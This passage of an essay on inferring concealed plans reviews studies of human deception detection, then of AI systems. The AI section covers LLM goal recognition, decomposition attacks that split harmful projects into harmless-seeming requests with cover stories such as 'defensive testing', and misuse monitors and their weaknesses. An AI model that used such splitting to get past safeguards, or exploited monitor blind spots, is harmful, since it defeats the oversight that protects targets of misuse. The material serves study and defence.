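In *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019), 180 people played investigators who had to judge whether a man in custody was a gang's hired killer. The prior probability that he was the killer was 10%. Two police inspectors gave their opinions. Honest inspectors would be right 95% of the time, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the gang, in which case they knew the truth and would always lie.

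Participants received all these figures, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for how suspicious they should have become.

| What the inspectors reported | Correct probability that they work for the gang | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Both said he was not the killer | About 1% | Raised their estimates |
| Both said he was the killer | About 52% | Raised their estimates too little |
| They disagreed | 0% | Gave an average of 25% |

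Honest inspectors would usually clear the suspect, since he is probably innocent, whereas corrupt inspectors would clear him only if he were the killer. If both inspectors clear him, the probability of corruption should therefore fall, but only 10% of participants who heard these reports recognised this. Honest inspectors would both accuse him only if he were the killer, which is unlikely, or if each had made a separate mistake, so two accusations make corruption much more likely.

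Two inspectors who both know the truth and always lie must give the same answer, so disagreement should have ruled out this kind of deception. Instead, participants became more suspicious than they were at the start. Hearing from a suspected source seems to have made people think about deception, whatever the source said.

People did better when independent witnesses, first a forensic expert and then an eyewitness, supported or contradicted the inspectors. Depending on the reports, between 56% and 77% of participants correctly said whether corruption had become more or less likely, compared with the third expected from guessing. Their numerical estimates were still too high when the inspectors had cleared the suspect and too low when they had accused him.

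These liars were much simpler than the fox. A real informant can tell the truth for years to protect one important lie, and Pilditch and colleagues left that case to later work. The instructions also told participants what the inspectors wanted, so they did not have to infer it. Even so, the result supports the householder's decision to phone the letting agent instead of thinking harder about what the neighbour has told her.

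### Auditors who ask what managers want

Company accounts are a harder test, because nobody tells the auditor whether the managers are hiding anything, or what it is. In *Detecting deception*, Johnson and colleagues (2001) gave four cases to 24 auditors, all partners in international accounting firms. The auditors did not know that the cases described real companies that had committed financial fraud. Many of the auditors failed to detect the fraud, while a few consistently succeeded.

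Auditors seldom encounter fraud, so experience with it could not easily explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues propose that the successful auditors relied on habits of thought learned from everyday deception. These habits resemble what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, predicting what someone will do by considering what they believe and want. When such an auditor finds an inconsistency, she interprets it by considering the managers' goals and the actions open to them.

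Suppose a company's stock of unsold goods has grown much faster than its sales. One auditor might attribute this to a poor forecast. Another might ask whether the managers needed to report a higher profit and could have done so by overvaluing the stock. She can then check this possible plan by looking for other entries the managers would have had to falsify.

On this account, auditors who failed had gaps or errors in the accounting knowledge they needed to apply these habits. An auditor who doesn't realise that overvalued stock increases profit can't connect the overvaluation with the managers' goal, even if she is shrewd about people.

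Johnson and colleagues built a computer model that used the proposed habits and detected the frauds in the cases. They then introduced errors into the model to match each auditor's. The altered versions accounted for 84 of the 96 results, one for each auditor on each case. This shows that the theory can describe the failures, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the researchers took the errors from the same cases. In addition, all four companies were fraudulent, so an auditor who accused every client would have scored perfectly.

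A later thesis, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, tested by experiment whether thinking about managers' goals helps auditors. Some auditors were prompted to connect the warning signs in a client's accounts with what its managers were trying to achieve. They identified more of the ways the managers were most likely to be committing fraud than auditors without the prompt. This is better evidence than inferring the benefit from who succeeded, because the researcher controlled which auditors received the prompt.

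Auditors can also become more accurate without considering goals. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, experienced auditors read what chief executives had told investors in conference calls. They judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones, unless they had first read that signs of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, can help to reveal deception. The researchers had expected that auditors would have learned to overlook signs of fraud and that the instruction would weaken this habit. Noticing discomfort in an executive's words gives an auditor a reason to investigate, but the auditor still has to find out what the executive has done.

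### Setting the evidence against rival explanations

Richards Heuer devised *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), a formal method for intelligence analysts to keep several explanations in mind. His work on the psychology of intelligence analysis is a standard text in American agencies. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

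The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. She sets aside evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. She then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it, because plenty of evidence can also fit a false hypothesis. Finally, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and lists future events that would change her mind.

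The householder's table might look like this.

| Evidence | Burglary | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| He asked for the holiday dates | Consistent | Consistent |
| He admired the dog | Consistent | Consistent |
| He gave her a key to his own house | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| He has offered no favours to anyone else | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The table makes her consider both plans and shows that the compliment to the dog doesn't help her choose between them. But each plan now has one item against it, so a simple count gives a tie. The count ignores how strong each item is. By her earlier estimates, the key to his house halved the odds of burglary and the absence of other favours multiplied them by four, so together they doubled the odds. The count also omits the prior. If 1 such neighbour in 100 were a burglar, doubling the odds would raise the probability of burglary only to about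 2%.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, feared that ACH could even make analysts easier to deceive. In their example, inspectors in a country detect krypton gas, which Stech and Elsässer describe as a by-product of uranium enrichment. An analyst who asks how well enrichment explains the gas may conclude that the country has a nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country full of pipelines the gas would be weak evidence of enrichment. The country might also release the gas to make its neighbours think it had a weapons programme.

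Stech and Elsässer's version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), called ACH-CD for "counter-deception", adds deception to the list of hypotheses. The analyst also estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. The ratio of these estimates, called the likelihood ratio, shows how much a deceiver could gain by faking the evidence. For military operations, Stech and Elsässer also wrote software that generates possible plans from an enemy's goals, then identifies which events the enemy would have to hide, which he might fake, and which would be uninformative.

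They also wanted analysts to separate deception from ordinary faults. Fog or an enemy smokescreen may hide a ship from a camera, and a single photograph may look the same in either case. Unlike unrelated faults, a deliberate deception should leave a consistent pattern across several sources, such as smoke coordinated with a misleading radio message or an agent's false report.

### The Japanese navy before Midway

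Stech and Elsässer illustrated their method with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Japanese navy planned to invade Midway Island and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. American codebreakers and analysts had reconstructed about 90% of the plan. The Americans sent their carriers to wait near Midway and used false radio traffic to suggest that they were still in the South-west Pacific. In Bruce's terms, operations in the south were the virtual plan, and the ambush was the concealed one. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

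Japanese planners had raised the correct hypothesis, an ambush, in their own exercises, but they dismissed it or took inadequate precautions against it. They considered their hypotheses one at a time and never compared all of them with all the evidence.

Some of that evidence was odd. The radio traffic suggested the carriers were in the south, but nobody had seen them there after 17 May, and they had no obvious objective in the area. Patrols from Midway had extended their range from 500 to 700 miles. Stech and Elsässer entered such facts into a Bayesian network and calculated how the probabilities might have changed as the evidence accumulated.

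| What the Americans would do | Starting probability | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then send their carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | Under 2% |
| Be surprised and not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Know of the attack and wait in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

These figures do not show that a Japanese analyst would have reached the same conclusion. Stech and Elsässer chose the network's probabilities themselves, more than 60 years later and knowing about the ambush. Moving from the starting figures to the final ones requires the evidence as a whole to be at least 350 times more probable under the ambush than under the response the Japanese expected. When Stech and Elsässer just counted items of evidence using ACH-CD, nine favoured the ambush and seven opposed it, while eight favoured the expected response and nine opposed it. That count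 gave good reason to doubt the Japanese plan but did not support a probability anywhere near 98%.

Their most practical suggestion, which does not depend on these numbers, is for the observer to force the actor either to act on his virtual plan or to abandon it. For example, the Japanese could have pretended to attack in the Coral Sea in late May. Carriers that were really in the south would probably have responded, so if none had appeared, the Japanese might have realized that the radio traffic was false.

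### Whether the method improves judgement

Controlled tests of ACH have been less encouraging. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 trainee and working analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. One group had half a day of ACH training and then used the method on a problem, while the other had no ACH training and could use any method.

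Each analyst had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The problem included the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man (such as the language he spoke), and how common each fact was in each tribe. The largest tribe made up 45% of the population, but the evidence gave the highest probability, 46%, to a tribe that made up 30%.

| | Trained in ACH | No training |
|---|---|---|
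| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on its assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training changed how analysts worked without making them more accurate. They paid more attention to which facts were informative, but most ignored the sizes of the tribes, since considering them is a step ACH does not include. Both groups were only slightly more accurate than the one in four expected from guessing. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed probability judgements from the same experiment and found that the ACH group's estimates were less consistent with the rules of probability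 and marginally less accurate.

Most analysts in the ACH group did not fully follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been trained to do, and most of the others counted evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts apply it after brief training. That is the version that matters to an agency, but the results may understate what the method could do. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

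Dhami and colleagues reviewed earlier tests, which were even smaller. In one of them, Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. The reduction occurred only among people without experience as analysts, who had more of this bias to begin with.

The tribe problem involved no deception, since the man had taken a truth serum and the instructions told analysts that all the information was accurate. Dhami and colleagues saw no reason why a method that failed on such a tidy problem would do better with misleading evidence. This is reasonable, but a table might still help an analyst who would not otherwise have considered deception. The tribe problem could not test for that benefit because it supplied all four hypotheses. ACH-CD addresses the neglect of likelihoods and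 priors, but a reconstruction of one battle can't show whether analysts would use it correctly.

### Inferring a plan or only suspecting one

An observer can correctly suspect someone without knowing what that person is planning, and most of these studies did not require observers to identify the plan.

| Study | What the observer had to judge | What the judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | Which resident took the snack | Identifying the culprit, with the aim already known |
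| Masters and colleagues | Whether to flag or stop an agent | Suspicion |
| Le and colleagues | Which goal a player was pursuing | Goal recognition, by a program |
| Pilditch and colleagues | How likely it was that two inspectors were lying | Suspicion, with the motive already known |
| Johnson and colleagues | Whether accounts concealed a fraud | Detecting a manipulation, probably by inferring the managers' aims |
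| *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy* | How managers were most likely committing fraud | Inferring possible plans |
| *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection* | Whether a chief executive was being deceptive | Suspicion |
| Dhami and colleagues | Which tribe a man belonged to | Choosing between hypotheses, without deception |

A viewer in the robot experiment could press "Suspicious" because a robot was near a scanner, without knowing why it had wandered off twice on the way. The crumb detectives already knew what the thief had done and why, and only had to choose between two people. Participants in the experiments on detail in statements, trivia players and marbles also had to judge only whether someone was lying, without having to work out the purpose of the lie.

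The auditors' task was most like the householder's, because they had to connect small inconsistencies with something the managers wanted. But the auditors had years of training in how companies keep accounts and could recognise many kinds of fraud, while the householder may have only a general idea of how burglars work.

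## How well AI systems infer concealed plans

Language models are trained on far more text about burglary, fraud and hacking than any householder has read, so they are more likely to have the right plan among their candidates, but they still have to identify it from a few observed steps. Some researchers have tested how well models do this when the actor is honest. Others have studied what happens when a user hides a harmful project from an AI assistant by splitting it into harmless-looking requests.

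### Recognising the goals of honest actors

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on standard goal recognition problems, in which an actor stacked lettered blocks, delivered packages by lorry or worked with robots at a dock. Each problem described the starting situation and the effects of every action, listed the possible goals (about 14 on average), and showed some or all of the actor's steps, in order and without errors. The model gave each goal a probability, named the most probable goal or goals, and then explained its answer. For comparison, the researchers ran a method based on landmarks, which are conditions that any plan for a goal must meet at some point. This method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks achieved.

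An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal, however many others it also named.

| Recogniser | True goal included, 10% of plan visible | Goals named | True goal included, whole plan visible | Goals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 1.3 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 4.9 | 97% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 4.6 | 79% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4.1 | 45% | 1.8 |

All three models in the table come from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 was the company's most advanced model at the time. The fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no answer.

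With a tenth of the plan visible, GPT-5.4 included the true goal in its answers slightly more often than the landmark method did, but it named 4.6 goals on average, while the landmark method named only 1.3. Picking that many goals at random would have included the true one about a third of the time for GPT-5.4 and a tenth of the time for the landmark method. To allow for this, Gusmão and colleagues also calculated *precision*, which gives an answer full credit for naming only the true goal, half credit for naming it along with one other, and so on. On that measure the landmark method scored 39%, GPT-OSS-20B 28% and GPT-5.4 15%. With the whole plan visible, GPT-OSS-20B scored 94%, the landmark method 89% and GPT-5.4 66%.

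More evidence did not always help. When the visible share of the plan rose from 10% to 30%, GPT-5.4 went from listing 4.6 goals per answer to 2.0, and the share of answers that included the true goal fell from 47% to 37%. It was ruling out goals faster than the evidence justified. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, so its answers probably depended more on which goals seemed natural than on what the actor had done. Such an observer would be easy to deceive, because a deceiver chooses a virtual plan that seems natural.

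GPT-5.4 could see every move in one of the block problems, so it only had to work out where the moves led, but it got the final stack wrong. In another problem, with 30% of the steps visible, it correctly narrowed the list to four goals that included the true one, then settled on a single goal too soon. GPT-4o gave reasons that contradicted its own probabilities and tended to favour the first goal listed. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook a halfway stage for the finished result, though it had not been told that steps might be missing.

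Each model gave its probabilities before its explanation, so the explanation may not show how the model reached them. Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning first but did not test this. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may therefore have done worse partly because it worked through each problem less before answering. Companies have since released much stronger models, but nobody appears to have published their results on these problems.

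### Users who divide a harmful project

An AI assistant can itself be the target of deception. Most assistants refuse to help with an obviously harmful project, so in a *decomposition attack*, the user divides the project into requests that each look harmless and combines the results. The assistant is then in the same position as the householder, because each request is permitted and fits an innocent plan.

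Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The attackers broke into a small number of their targets, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. They gave Claude what Anthropic calls "small, seemingly innocent tasks", without the context that would have revealed their purpose, and told it that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

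In Bruce's terms, the defensive test was the virtual plan and the espionage was the concealed plan. The two overlap a great deal, since an honest tester also maps a network and looks for weaknesses in it. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, and Anthropic's investigators spent the next ten days mapping its full extent. The case shows that this kind of deception can work outside a laboratory, but it's unclear how much dividing the work helped, because the attackers also used a cover story and a company can describe only the campaigns it has caught.

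Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated the work, not in technical skill.

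Controlled tests separate the effect of dividing a project from the effect of a cover story. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, such as stealing data or tampering with audit records. They tested seven AI agents (models that can use software tools), including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of the agents refused 88–96% of the tasks when given each one whole, but when given the same tasks in parts, they refused a request in only 6–17% of them. These six agents completed 43–68% of the divided tasks and at most 3% of the whole ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24% of whole tasks and 2% of divided ones. Most failures on divided tasks came from mistakes in using the software rather than refusals.

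The researchers cleared the conversation after each request to imitate a user who keeps opening new accounts, so the agents never saw a series of requests. These figures therefore don't show that the agents were bad at inferring a plan from one. Three separate safety classifiers also rated about 97% of the individual requests harmless, so an agent that refused them would have had to refuse a lot of ordinary work too.

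An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether seeing a user's other requests helps detect misuse. It used biology and computer security questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. Attackers who put the 50 biology questions directly to GPT-5 got about 1% right, while those who split them into smaller questions got 51% right.

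The researchers then measured how well various detectors could tell the harmful requests from harmless ones, using a score called AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on divided requests, and 0.76 after training on examples of them.

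Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues next kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small classifier they had trained. Weak clues are more useful to a model that can infer what they have in common. But every detector raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's activity.

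### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A company that runs an AI assistant can use a second system, called a *monitor*, to check each conversation for signs of a harmful plan. Like the assistant, a monitor that judges each message separately can miss a plan spread across several messages. A *sequence monitor* instead rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives and rates how suspicious it has become, for example from 1 to 10. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the company can stop the assistant before it acts. A request to email some employees looks ordinary alone, but it looks suspicious to a monitor that has also read the email and found that it tricks people into giving away their passwords.

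*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some transcripts contain a divided project. Others contain a *prompt injection*, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless tasks and cases where the agent refuses the harmful request.

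The table gives results on divided projects for four of the configurations. The same language model served as the monitor in all four, and each configuration was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
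| Whole conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | The quoted evidence | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

A monitor can achieve an AUC of 0.95, which is good separation, without inferring a plan. In about nine tenths of the harmful transcripts, the agent at some point does something harmful in itself, such as entering an account without permission. A monitor that reads only the current message can recognise such an action, which helps explain its AUC of 0.90. But reading the whole conversation raised the share of harmful transcripts flagged from 78% to 94%.

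The transcripts were also artificial. One language model wrote the agent's messages and invented the results of its actions. The model had access to the user's harmful goal, so the agent sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked it to. This could make the harmful transcripts easier to recognise than real ones. Pramod and colleagues add that good results on their benchmark do not show how a monitor would perform against a user trying to evade it.

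A monitor's accuracy can depend as much on what it judges as on how much it reads. On prompt injections, the configuration that judged the intent of the tasks had an AUC of only 0.52, while the one that read the same conversation but judged the agent's current action scored 0.99. The harmful instruction appears in the transcripts whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction can't distinguish obedience from refusal.

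### When the alarm comes

The AUC doesn't reflect when in the conversation the monitor raised an alarm. An alarm is too late if the agent has already sent stolen data to an attacker, but one raised at the first message may stop someone who has done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a *harm window*. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent takes the action that achieves the user's overall goal. The last column of the table shows how often a monitor's first alarm came inside this window.

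The worked example is a 72-message transcript in which the user's overall goal is to steal a company's financial data.

| Message | What the agent does | An alarm here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts a fraudulent email but does not send it | Early |
| 25 | Announces that it will send the email | On time: the window opens |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's system as an employee | On time |
| 67 | Announces that it will send out the stolen data | On time |
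| 68 | Sends the data | On time: the window closes |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

This window is unusually long, at 44 messages. The median for divided projects was 10 messages, and for prompt injections it was 2.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33–50% of harmful divided projects. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered them by about 12 percentage points on average. Prompt injections were easier to time, with a best result of 95%.

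Nearly all the badly timed alarms on divided projects came too early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that preparatory steps that caused no direct harm had often triggered the alarm. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful. Many of the early alarms were only slightly early, since allowing alarms up to four messages before the window opened raised the timing scores of five configurations by 14 to 27 percentage points.

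An early alarm can be correct in plan recognition. The householder wants to recognise a burglary while the neighbour is still asking about the holiday, before he does anything harmful, but the harm window standard would count her as too early. That standard is better suited to deciding when a company should block someone, because honest users take many of the same preparatory steps. Suspecting a plan early could still be useful if the company responded by watching more closely. *TRACE* (2026) grades conversations on a scale that leaves room for this. One level is for a conversation whose harmful direction is apparent but whose latest request would be safe to answer, and a higher level is for one in which a helpful answer would itself be harmful.

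The benchmark's refusals raise a similar problem. The researchers created them by copying a harmful transcript up to a certain point and then having the agent refuse to continue. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the transcripts even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but the alarms would be correct if the monitor were meant to find users with harmful plans.

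### What more context gains and costs

Reading more of the record takes more computing. A monitor that rereads the conversation from the beginning at each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages over a 30-message conversation, instead of 30. More text can also distract the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they are given less to read. Among Pramod and colleagues' own monitors of divided projects, the one with the best timing worked from selected quotations.

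Even a complete conversation may reveal little if the user has spread the project over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that a standard monitor caught such attacks only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. They built a monitor that compares conversations across accounts. It gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with others on similar subjects. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and judges whether they belong to one attack.

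One study compared a new monitor with a standard one by hiding attacks on computer systems among 100 times as many harmless conversations. When each monitor wrongly stopped 1.47% of the harmless conversations, the new one caught 65.8% of the attacks and the standard one caught 55%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Its language model reads groups of conversations only rarely, so about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay.

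The gain is useful but modest, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that it shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. At that error rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly stop 14,700 of them, and since attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Simpler ways of adding context can be worse. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor for traffic that a provider can't trace to particular users. In the tests it reports, a competing method called Window Monitor wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic.

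All these methods depend on knowing which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that a monitor can't reliably stop divided projects if it can't link the requests, and that stronger identity checks would reduce users' access and privacy. To link requests, a company has to record what people ask for and compare each customer's conversations with other customers'. Someone who asks about an illness, a debt or an employer's misconduct may have good reason not to want that. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and warn that high AUCs do not show that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

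More context also does little to help honest people whose work resembles an attack. A professional security tester looks for weaknesses in a network, tries to get in and records what she could have taken. A monitor that reads all of her requests will correctly infer a plan to break into a company. Unlike the spies of 2025, she has the company's permission, but anyone can claim that in a conversation. The provider could ask the network's owner whether it had hired her, just as the householder could telephone the letting agent. That would settle many cases, but the provider would have to tell the owner what its customer was doing, and an honest tester would have to wait for the answer before starting work.
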